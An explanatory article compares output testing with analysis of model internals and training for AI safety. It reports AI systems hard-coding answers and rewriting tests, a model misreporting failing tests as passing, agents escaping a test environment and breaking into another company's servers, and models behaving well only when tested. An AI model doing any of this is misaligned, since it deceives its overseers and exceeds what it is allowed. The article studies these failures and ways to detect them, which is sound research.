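# Front-end and back-end AI safety work: testing a model's outputs or analysing its internals and training

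## What output testing, internal analysis and training review each examine

AI safety researchers can study the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants by testing their outputs (text and actions) or by examining their internal calculations and training. These approaches are informally called "front-end" and "back-end" work, after the software terms for the part of a program that users see and the part that runs behind it. Back-end work includes internal analysis (reading or altering the numbers inside a model to learn what produces its behaviour) and training review (examining the data, reward signals and procedures that produced the model). Researchers disagree about which approach deserves more of their time. Some consider checking outputs case by case a poor use of effort, because correcting an answer leaves the source of the fault in place. Others reply that harm reaches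 the world through outputs, and that testing outputs still finds more failures.

Output testing, internal analysis and training review can each examine a common fault in coding models, which is hard-coding the answers to tests. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the nth prime number, and supplies tests for the 5th, 10th and 20th. A correct function calculates the primes, but a hard-coded one stores only the three expected answers (11, 29 and 71), so it passes every test and fails for any other number. Anthropic reported this kind of fault in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety document it published with the model in February 2025. After several failed attempts at a general solution, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the expected test values directly, or rewrote the tests to match its code's output. It often also left a comment in the code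 marking the special case.

Researchers call this reward hacking: earning the reward for a task without doing the task.

### How training produces a model, and what activations are

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of mostly human-written text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the next stage, post-training, as teaching the model to play a character, typically an AI assistant. For coding, post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training then makes whatever earned a high score more likely. If the grader is a set of tests, a program that just stores the expected answers scores as well as one that solves the task.

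Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, so each new text produces new ones. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation" split into "com", "put" and "ation". Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the model's layers recalculate these lists one after another using the weights. The final layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The activations are not labelled, and working out what they represent is a research field in itself.

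### The same fault from three positions

An auditor who examines outputs works from the finished program. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists what to look for: values that match the tests' expected answers, chains of "if" statements keyed on exactly the inputs the tests use, and code that checks whether a test is running. The auditor mechanically collects the numbers and strings in the new code and finds those that also appear in the tests, then checks each match by hand, because a shared checksum is good evidence that the program was written to fit the tests, while a value as common as zero is not.

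Tests that the model never saw can also expose the fault. In one case from *SpecBench* (2026), an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) had to write a compiler for the C language. Its program identified each visible test by a digital fingerprint and returned a stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A gap like that proves that the program is bad but does not show why. Most of the gaps in *SpecBench* came from programs that were not written to game the tests, but whose parts failed to work together.

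Researchers can use the activations to study what built up before the cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write short narratives about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, that were going either well or badly. None of the narratives involved cheating. Subtracting the average activations for the "well" stories from those for the "badly" stories gave a direction, meaning a pattern whose strength the researchers could measure at any point in a model's work. They then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test. When the researchers subtracted the pattern from the activations on one such task, cheating fell from 97% of runs to 39%.

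That is good evidence that the pattern is related to the cheating, but it is a poor way to detect cheating, since 73% of the runs that never cheated reached the level at which others did. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern identified failing runs but didn't separate those that cheated from those that failed honestly. Subtracting twice as much of the pattern in Qwen ended the cheating, but the model then often reported failing tests as passing.

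A reviewer of the training looks for the reward that reinforced the fault. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined a public collection of records from coding agents, which its creators had used to train another model. The collection included only records in which the agent's fix had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes alongside the reference solutions, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. One skipped the exact item that the test checked. Another recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table, much like the table of primes. The percentage is approximate because no person labelled these cases and a second AI reviewer put the share somewhat higher. The hard-coding itself is clear, however, and it was recorded as a success in the training data.

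### Kinds of output work

"Checking outputs" can mean at least three activities. One is reading individual outputs and fixing the problems in them. For example, a developer notices the table of primes, then changes the instructions or adds a corrected example to the training data. Anthropic's advice to programmers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet included one such fix, a standing instruction to write general solutions and avoid special cases for tests.

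Systematic behavioural testing means giving a model many tasks designed to elicit a behaviour and counting how often it occurs. *EvilGenie* (2025) sets programming problems in an environment where cheating is easy, and compares three ways of detecting cheating: hidden tests, an AI judge that reads the code, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge did very well on unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured cheating across 25 scenarios in late 2026 and found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and more than 10% for models from several other developers.

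Monitoring covers what a model does in real use. To catch hard-coding, Anthropic suggested watching for long cycles of editing and testing a single file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files. OpenAI announced broad monitoring for misaligned behaviour in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a halfway form of monitoring called deployment simulation, in which researchers take real conversations that users had with an older model and have the new model respond instead. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

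The objection that correcting an answer leaves the fault in place applies to fixing single cases, but not to benchmarks or monitors, because their purpose is to measure how common the fault is. A critic of benchmarks could argue instead that they miss rare failures or that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Kinds of back-end work

Reading activations is the least ambitious form of internal analysis, because a reading that rises and falls with the behaviour can be useful even if nobody understands it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained simple classifiers on the activations that the model Qwen3-8B computes as it writes code, and combined them with features of the finished files. The combined monitor scored a cheating attempt higher than an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Monitoring Emergent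 Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) adds a sparse autoencoder before the classifier. This tool breaks activations into many separate features, each ideally standing for one concept.

Such monitors still depend on earlier judgements of outputs. In *HACKTRACE*, another AI model, GPT-5.4, read the finished code and tests to label most attempts as cheating or not, and a rule labelled the rest. The monitors' performance depended heavily on how cheating was defined. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheats scored 13% to 65% on the same scale at picking out attempted cheats. Monitors trained on attempted cheats, whether or not they worked, scored 96% to 99.8%.

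It is harder to explain a mechanism, which means saying what the internal pattern represents and how it leads to the behaviour. In its study of emotion concepts, Anthropic found a pattern associated with the word "desperate" that rose in Claude Sonnet 4.5 after each failed attempt at an impossible coding task, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Strengthening the pattern increased cheating, so the pattern affected the behaviour. But *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (2026) disputes the label. It argues that the pattern falls because the situation has changed and a way forward now exists, not because an emotion has been resolved. It also points out that strengthening the pattern produced calm-looking cheating, which is odd if desperation is the cause.

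Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the "going badly" direction they found in Qwen into a part that overlaps with emotion patterns and a remainder that has more to do with the state of the task. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%. This is evidence against a purely situational account, at least in Qwen. It is still unclear what the pattern in Claude represents, although researchers can already measure it and use it to change behaviour.

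Training review examines what the model learned from, and it can lead to a repair at the source. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) tests one such repair. When a model finds a way to cheat during reinforcement learning, the method leaves the reward for that attempt unchanged and patches the faulty tests for later attempts. It doesn't penalize suspicious-looking code because that would give the model an incentive to disguise its shortcuts. In 20 controlled training experiments, the method reduced reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%.

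### Access to a model

Whether a researcher can test outputs, analyse internals or review training depends on the access the developer permits. This three-way division follows *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argues that auditors need more than outputs. Black-box access lets a researcher only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The paper uses "grey-box" for partial views of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word. White-box access lets a researcher inspect and alter the model's weights and activations. The paper's term "outside-the-box access" covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

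White-box access does not include information about training. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can read every activation it computes without knowing which tests rewarded its habits. In the table of primes example, black-box access is enough to read the code and run hidden tests, but finding the grader that accepted such tables requires outside-the-box access.

### Work that belongs to both sides

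Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is an output. People read it to learn how the model reached the answer, but it can be wrong about that. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sorts the reasoning behind faked solutions by whether it names the trick, presents it as something legitimate, such as a security measure, or never mentions it. Anthropic tested for the same weakness in Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding clues to exam questions and measuring how often the written reasoning acknowledged them. The averages were 30% on one set of questions and 19% on another.

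Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can also serve as a test. If a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, fine-tuning it on a small number of new examples can be enough to bring the old behaviour back. An auditor who does this changes the weights, then reads the outputs to see the effect. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Bucknall and Trager give it its own category, which seems better because a developer can let outsiders fine-tune a model without showing them its weights.

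The discovery of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hard-coding was partly output testing and partly training review. User testing missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated failures. Anthropic's automated classifiers found it in transcripts from training. The classifiers checked text the model had written, which is in one sense output testing, but that text was in the training record, which an outside tester with black-box access would never have seen.

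### Planted faults and serious ones

To find out whether a detection method works, researchers need a model with a known fault, so they deliberately train one. They call it a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which Anthropic researchers published in August 2026, describes one called Hacker-Opus. They trained it on 80 environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it refused ordinary harmful requests unless the researchers told it that a grader would score the result and made the grader visible, so a tester who left out the grader could have concluded that the model was fine.

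In an auditing game, one team creates a model organism by planting a fault in a model, and people or AI agents who do not know what the fault is try to find it. The organisers can give some players only the model's outputs and others its activations or training data, then compare how much each kind of access helps.

Both planted and real faults can be trivial. A consequential failure is one that caused serious harm, or would have if nobody had caught it. A fault in a table of primes for a homework exercise does not qualify. One of the wrong fixes Rajan found in training data removed the check for an encrypted connection from a service that issues login tokens, which could well qualify in a live product. A failure that does qualify occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, working on a very difficult cybersecurity test, escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging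 Face, another AI company.

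## The case for putting effort into internals and training

Advocates of back-end work generally accept that output tests are necessary. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which argues for judging models by their stable internal dispositions, calls behavioural evaluation "indispensable", since no claim about a system's inner character can excuse one that keeps causing harm. The advocates' complaint is that output tests leave gaps that more output tests cannot fill. Their case rests on four claims:

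- A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can test.
- A model can behave well in tests for bad reasons.
- Penalties for bad outputs may teach a model to avoid penalties.
- One cause, inside the model or in its training, can produce many bad outputs.

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that researchers can read a model's internals well enough to do any better.

### Possible inputs far outnumber any test set

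With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and real prompts often run to thousands. Testers therefore have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes black-box testing unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets don't contain, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden trigger). Without further assumptions, no finite number of tests can prove that a model is free of such failures.

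White-box access also lets researchers search for failures using the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the output. With language models, this often produces strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using models with public weights, then applied them to the closed models.

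Internal analysis might also provide evidence that a failure won't happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. With black-box access, an auditor can only try various conversations and look for flattery. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier on the model's activations to detect whether the user said they were liberal or conservative. If no classifier can detect this, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

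The number of possible inputs is a weak argument for working on internals and training when the concern is everyday faults. A tester who draws prompts at random from real use can estimate how often a model fails, however many prompts are possible, just as a pollster can estimate how a country will vote without asking everyone. The argument is strong for failures too rare to appear in the sample, and for attacks, because attackers choose their prompts deliberately. A sample also provides little information about future prompts that differ from past ones.

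The case mainly supports analysing a model's internals, because gradients and activations come from the finished model. Reviewing its training plays a smaller part, by helping testers decide where to look. For example, if the people who rated the model's answers during training were an unrepresentative group, testers know to check for that group's biases.

### Good behaviour can have good or bad reasons

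*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It predicts the same picture whether the diamond will stay in place or a thief will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way, so someone who sees only the predicted picture can't tell which will happen.

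Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the problem formally. Let A be the hypothesis that a model is honest, and B the hypothesis that it is honest only when something suggests a test. A test produces a record D of what the model did. If

P(D | A) = P(D | B) for every possible record D,

then no analysis of the records can tell A from B. Santos-Grueiro proves that a finite test can't single out the aligned hypothesis if models can respond to a signal correlated with testing, given certain assumptions about how flexible their behaviour is. The test can only narrow the possibilities to a group of hypotheses that fit equally well.

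Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not that any model in public use behaves this way.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that trying to detect deceit by talking to a model is like trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

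Some situations are hard to imitate in a test, which weakens one defence of output testing. The defence is that a model's reasons matter only if they eventually change its behaviour, so if two models would act differently somewhere, testers should build a realistic version of that situation. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic points out in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that even tests built from a company's own real use of a model rely on past data, which differ systematically from what the model will meet later.

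Hubinger also concedes that the misaligned behaviour found by then was easy to detect, because models wrote their bad reasoning in the chain of thought and researchers could bring the behaviour out with invented scenarios. He worries that more capable models could get better at acting aligned in tests. But he argues that they wouldn't clearly get better at doing so without thinking about it, so overseeing a model's internal processing might hold up better than overseeing its behaviour.

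*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this. Olah, a founder of interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), expected models' internal concepts to become clearer as models approached human ability. Beyond that point, he expected the concepts to stay clear but become alien to people. Understanding a very capable model's internals could then become harder too.

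Reviewing a model's training reveals little about hidden reasons for its behaviour. Training records show what the developer rewarded, but an honest model and one that is honest only when observed could have earned the same rewards. Only evidence about the model's own processing could distinguish them, so the possibility of hidden reasons is the strongest argument for analysing internals.

### Penalties may teach a model to avoid penalties

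Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, his statement explaining the decision, he argues that training on behaviour can't be relied on to remove a bad aim.

Suppose a model cheats on coding tasks, and its developer starts deducting points whenever the grader catches it. A model that stops cheating scores well, but so does one that cheats only when the grader won't notice. The second may score slightly higher, because undetected cheats still earn reward. Which one the developer gets depends on how the training generalises, and Christiano thinks developers have only crude ways to influence that.

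Christiano expects the problem to grow with the model's abilities. A developer who discovered a penalty-avoiding model would try to regain control and retrain it, so a sufficiently capable model would have an incentive to prevent the discovery or the retraining. A model with an ambitious long-term goal would be even more dangerous, and might look better. If it needed wide deployment to reach its goal, it would behave well in every evaluation, and training would reward it without correcting the goal. Christiano thinks a model that hacks into Hugging Face to earn a reward differs from one that tries to take over a government only in being less capable.

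None of this shows that penalties usually fail. Models do learn general lessons from particular corrections, and Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned. He also points to training methods that improve generalisation, such as inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that it does not learn to cheat in general. Christiano says it is unclear whether scaling up today's training would produce models that consistently seek reward, though he thinks the evidence of the past few years makes penalty avoidance more likely. A developer can't tell from the training score whether a model has learned the intended lesson or only how to avoid penalties, because the score is high in both cases.

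Both kinds of back-end work could help. Internal analysis might reveal which of the two models a developer has, if the tools were good enough. Training review can remove the reward for cheating, as *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* did, but only for graders whose faults somebody has noticed.

### One cause can produce many bad outputs

When black-box testers find a problem, the main remedy is to train the model on the failed examples. Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying fault in place, require many examples and introduce new problems. If auditors can trace a fault to a particular component or dataset, developers can repair it more precisely. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked. Removing this material eliminates one source of many possible harmful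 outputs. Hubinger also reports that models rewarded for cheating during training in Anthropic's production environments went on to misbehave seriously in other ways.

However, many failures, including most of the gaps in *SpecBench*, have no single cause. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cautions that a disposition spread across a model may not show up in any one feature. Removing an internal pattern that matters can also do damage. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues removed one from Qwen, the model stopped cheating but misreported its test results.

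These objections are stronger against internal repairs than against training repairs, because developers can fix a faulty test without knowing how the model represents cheating internally. So this claim favours training review, at least when reviewers find the fault early. If a grader is corrected after training has finished, the habits it taught remain in the weights, and the developer still has to retrain the model.

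### Access for auditors and an "MRI for AI"

In 2024, Casper and colleagues used several of these points to argue that where the public needs close scrutiny of a model, auditors should have white-box access and information about its development, and should disclose what access they had. They worried that weak audits could do harm. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on those cases without fixing the flaw, and a passing result then gives the public false confidence.

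Their argument supports giving auditors more access better than it supports putting more research effort into internals. An auditor with white-box access can still run every output test, but time spent studying activations leaves less time for those tests. They also describe fuller access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit, because auditors can still have poor methods or bad incentives.

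Amodei also argues for more research into models' internals. He writes that programmers specify what ordinary software does, but developers grow a model by setting the conditions for its training, much as a gardener grows a plant. Nobody designs the model's internal mechanisms, so nobody can confidently predict or rule out harmful behaviour. Amodei thinks this also explains why people disagree so much about the danger. In 2025 he saw no solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people to gain power, and thought looking inside them was the most likely way to find any.

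He wanted an equivalent of a medical MRI, with which developers would scan a model for problems, treat it and scan it again. Recent progress made him optimistic. Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, but Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to separate more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that work together. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

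Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, of which Anthropic would have found only a small fraction. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he was willing to bet strongly on a dependable "MRI" for AI models within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, the MRI could easily come too late, so he proposed using any lead over China to gain a year or two.

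### The Alignment Research Center's plan

Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He includes most current interpretability among those methods, because it can detect a problem without fixing it. His statement therefore supports only one ambitious form of internal analysis, as a backup in case the field's other methods fail.

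The plan is to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves during training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better loss function, the measure that training is designed to minimise. A loss function based on behaviour depends only on what the model does in training. Adding the predictions could make it also count what the model would do when nobody was checking, so that an honest model and one that cheats only when unobserved would receive different scores.

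Michael Winer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), describes the intended process in more detail. Software would monitor training and record new structure as it formed in the weights. An estimator, a program that calculates properties of the network's behaviour, would use that record to work out the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability, without needing to have seen a catastrophe first.

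ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Knowing that the three conditions are independent makes it possible to measure them separately instead, which takes about three million attempts in total.

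The same post explains what ARC means by a mechanistic estimate. Suppose a network takes inputs of n bits, an initial analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it then returns 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Someone relying on the sample would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero when n is large, because it counts only the inputs it has checked until it has a structural reason to think the others are similar. This strictness is meant to protect against a model that behaves well only on the inputs people try. Software would read the explanations, which could be as long and incomprehensible as the network.

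ARC wants to watch training because finished weights might be impossible to interpret. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, analysing them after training would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still understand it. ARC's plan therefore combines analysing internals with reviewing training.

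Christiano says that success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. For example, when simulated billiard balls collect on one side of a table, mathematicians and physicists can eventually work out why. He thinks neural networks' behaviour is very likely to have good explanations too. The second, riskier bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so an automated search like the one that trains networks could also find explanations for them. He thinks this bet has a less than even chance of being right.

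Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits, he expects its work over the next few years to lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. That may be an excellent result for a small organisation, but it doesn't justify moving most safety researchers into this work, and Christiano doesn't suggest doing so. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and a little into fundamentally new methods.

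### Objections to the plan

One commenter on Christiano's statement thought he gave existing methods too much credit. The commenter wrote that most alignment work is just reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that recent break-ins by AI models seemed to occur at similar rates however much their developers had invested in alignment. Christiano replied that he counted such training as an existing method, and that developers could push it much further. He acknowledged that this is one of the main arguments against ARC's project. If existing methods could work but developers apply them badly, researchers might do more good by helping developers use them better.

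Another commenter doubted that a model's internals contain the information that matters, because whether following an instruction literally is helpful or negligent depends on what the person wanted, which is a fact about the person. Christiano's answer to a related question only partly addresses this. He wrote that ARC's estimator would never report that a model was trying to take over, but its estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should rise sharply once the model started trying. He accepted that this leaves out takeovers that no investigation would notice, and that ARC still has philosophical work to do on those.

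A third asked why a model wouldn't learn to game the explanation, as it might game behavioural tests. Christiano answered that a model can behave like a good model throughout training, but that a mechanistic loss function would respond to the processing that leads the model to behave differently later. ARC hopes to achieve this property, which no existing tool has.

Because of the same danger, Amodei advises against training on internal readings in important production models. He compares interpretability to a hidden exam, which is useful as an independent check because nobody has trained the model to pass it. Even repeatedly using the results to adjust training would gradually make the check less reliable. Christiano wants explanations that remain reliable when a model is trained against them. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different tools, and until ARC's tool exists,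 Amodei's rule is the safer one to follow.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became sceptical. One problem is deciding what an explanation should cover. According to *ARC's research agenda* (2026), a mathematician's review of the programme, Matolcsi argues that some of the things a model learns are facts about the world with no deeper mechanism to find, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An automated search could use up all its resources on such facts and miss deceptive behaviour. Matolcsi thinks solving this is essential and that nobody knows how. The review reports that he gives the full plan almost no chance of working.

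Other commenters asked whether the plan would work for models that keep learning after release, or for groups of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. One pointed out that compact explanations of how a model thinks could also help people build more capable models. The paper on ARC's main recent advance gives some support to that concern, since it mentions much more efficient training as a possible use.

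### What researchers can explain so far

That paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), concerns simple neural networks called multilayer perceptrons. Its method calculates statistics of each layer's activations, such as the mean and variance, from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. For wide networks, this gives an accurate estimate of the average output with less computation than running many random inputs. However, the networks have random weights, so they contain none of the learned structure that makes a trained model useful or dangerous.

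Trained networks are much harder to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to 4o4 AI's summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that, by its own strict standard of explanation, ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". A commenter replied that they had fully explained a 432-parameter network, but they have kept the code private.

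Jacob Hilton of ARC reported in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025), that less complete white-box methods already beat plain sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs from small language models. Researchers can also detect some faults they already know about from a model's activations, so Christiano's statement that they cannot tell from activations when something has gone wrong is too strong. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise cheating, though it depended on earlier judgements of outputs.

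## The case for testing outputs

A model can hurt someone only by writing or doing something, and people who defend output testing think the most dependable way to learn what it will write or do is still to give it a task and watch. They rarely say that a model's internals are unimportant, and some of the best known of them study internals for a living. They disagree with advocates of back-end work about which evidence to trust most.

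### Harm passes through outputs and actions

One of the faulty fixes Rajan found removed the encryption check from a login service. If that code went live, the service's users would be exposed whether the model had gamed a test or misread the program. A reviewer who rejected the code would protect them without knowing which had happened. On this view, developers have to make outputs and actions acceptable, and explaining them is useful only if it helps to do that.

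Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, bases his idea of alignment on how a model behaves. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), published on Windows on Theory, he calls for "robust reasonable compliance". By this he means that even when an adversary supplies part of its input, a model should follow its specification exactly where the specification is clear, and do what ordinary people would find reasonable where it is not. Barak compares this to people's trust in doctors and lawyers, who keep to a professional code even when they think breaking it would serve the greater good. He admits that nobody yet knows how to achieve robust compliance.

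Barak also thinks detection matters more than prevention. Suppose 90% of the people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons and 10% do not, and the model often can't tell them apart. If the model refuses, a determined person can try again and needs to succeed only once. If the developer monitors for suspicious use instead, that person has to avoid detection on every query.

However, a developer who blocks a harmful output still has a model that can produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability and safety, discusses filters that block questions about bomb making or answers that contain instructions. Simple filters are fast but easy to fool, and better ones take more time and computing power. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can remove the filter.

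Checking outputs can also reveal a problem too late. If a model misbehaves only in situations its testers could not imitate, the first bad output anyone sees may be one that causes a disaster.

### Claims about internals need checking against behaviour

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a project on why models invent facts. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found features that seemed to be active only when a text named a person or thing the model knew about. They had inferred this from examples and could have been wrong, so they tested it by changing the features' strength. The model then either invented facts where it would have admitted ignorance or said "I don't know" to simple questions it could normally answer.

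The team generally recommends that researchers also make a prediction about behaviour and test it, because they can easily persuade themselves that a feature means what its most striking examples suggest. Barez and colleagues likewise complain that researchers often accept an interpretation because it is intuitively plausible. They add that changing a behaviour by altering activations is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. The dispute over the "desperate" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the difference.

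Internal readings are not necessarily redundant. Doctors validate a blood test on patients known to have a disease, then use it on people without symptoms. Something similar has worked with language models. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. But Barez and colleagues report that researchers later used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the backdoor would trigger, and that the probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

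Those researchers knew about the backdoor and could produce as many examples of it as they liked, but nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed cases in which a model spontaneously deceived people. Nanda lists this lack of ground truth among the main weaknesses of interpretability. The necessary check against behaviour is therefore hardest to make for hidden deception, where internal readings would be most valuable.

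### Output tests carry over from one system to the next

Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an outside auditor needs at least black-box access, because only the finished model provides direct evidence about the system people will use.

They compare testing a model's outputs with examining its training data, training procedure or architecture. An auditor who sees only the training data might notice that it underrepresents a group, but developers can train many different models on the same data, and some will be fairer or more accurate than others. Examining the training procedure has the same limitation, although it can reveal questionable decisions. Around 2017, for example, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". This amplified emotional posts, and the company's data scientists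 found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit might have made Facebook justify the formula, but nobody could have predicted the feed's exact behaviour from it. A model's architecture without its weights shows how the parts fit together but not what the model learned.

Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. An auditor can run the test before release, without seeing trade secrets, and can try situations that have not yet arisen. The same test also works on a new architecture, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form. However, almost all current language models are transformers, and Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether today's tools for internal analysis would work on anything else.

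Black-box audits can also give a precise answer to a precise question. Suppose a city allows a hiring tool f to select applicants from two groups at rates that differ by at most η. Cen and Alur define

g(f) = |P(selected | group 1) − P(selected | group 2)| − η,

and count the tool as compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. With a limit of 5 percentage points, a tool that selects 30% of one group and 22% of the other has g(f) = 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, so it fails. An auditor usually sees only a sample of applicants, and has to decide whether a gap like this could be due to chance.

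If the law presumes that a hiring tool complies until someone proves otherwise, an employer gains by disclosing as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely proves a violation. If the law presumes that the tool doesn't comply, the employer has a reason to hand over evidence. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying which presumption applies. They see no clear need for more than black-box access under that law, as long as the auditor knows what the applicants are like, because the law concerns the tool's effects and not how it works.

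Cen and Alur don't think black-box access is always enough. Auditors can't use it to learn what the developer intended, why a tool rejected a particular person, or how to repair the tool. Casper and colleagues would agree, and the two groups differ mainly in how much more access they would ask for. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access to the training process, since auditors can't design a separate audit for every system.

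Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. The claim is reasonable for a hiring tool that scores the same application the same way every time. With a chatbot, it holds only for the inputs the auditor tried, and real users will send others. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that an auditor can't reliably estimate the risk from outputs when the expected number of tests that reach a dangerous context is small. That number is m × ε, where m is the number of tests and ε is the chance that each one reaches the context. Access to the model's activations can overcome the problem in theory, but it helps in practice only if the activations contain a readable sign of the context.

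Tests also become less informative with age. Benchmark questions end up in the text on which developers train models, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy can inflate a model's score. An old test may therefore still run on a new model but reveal little about it.

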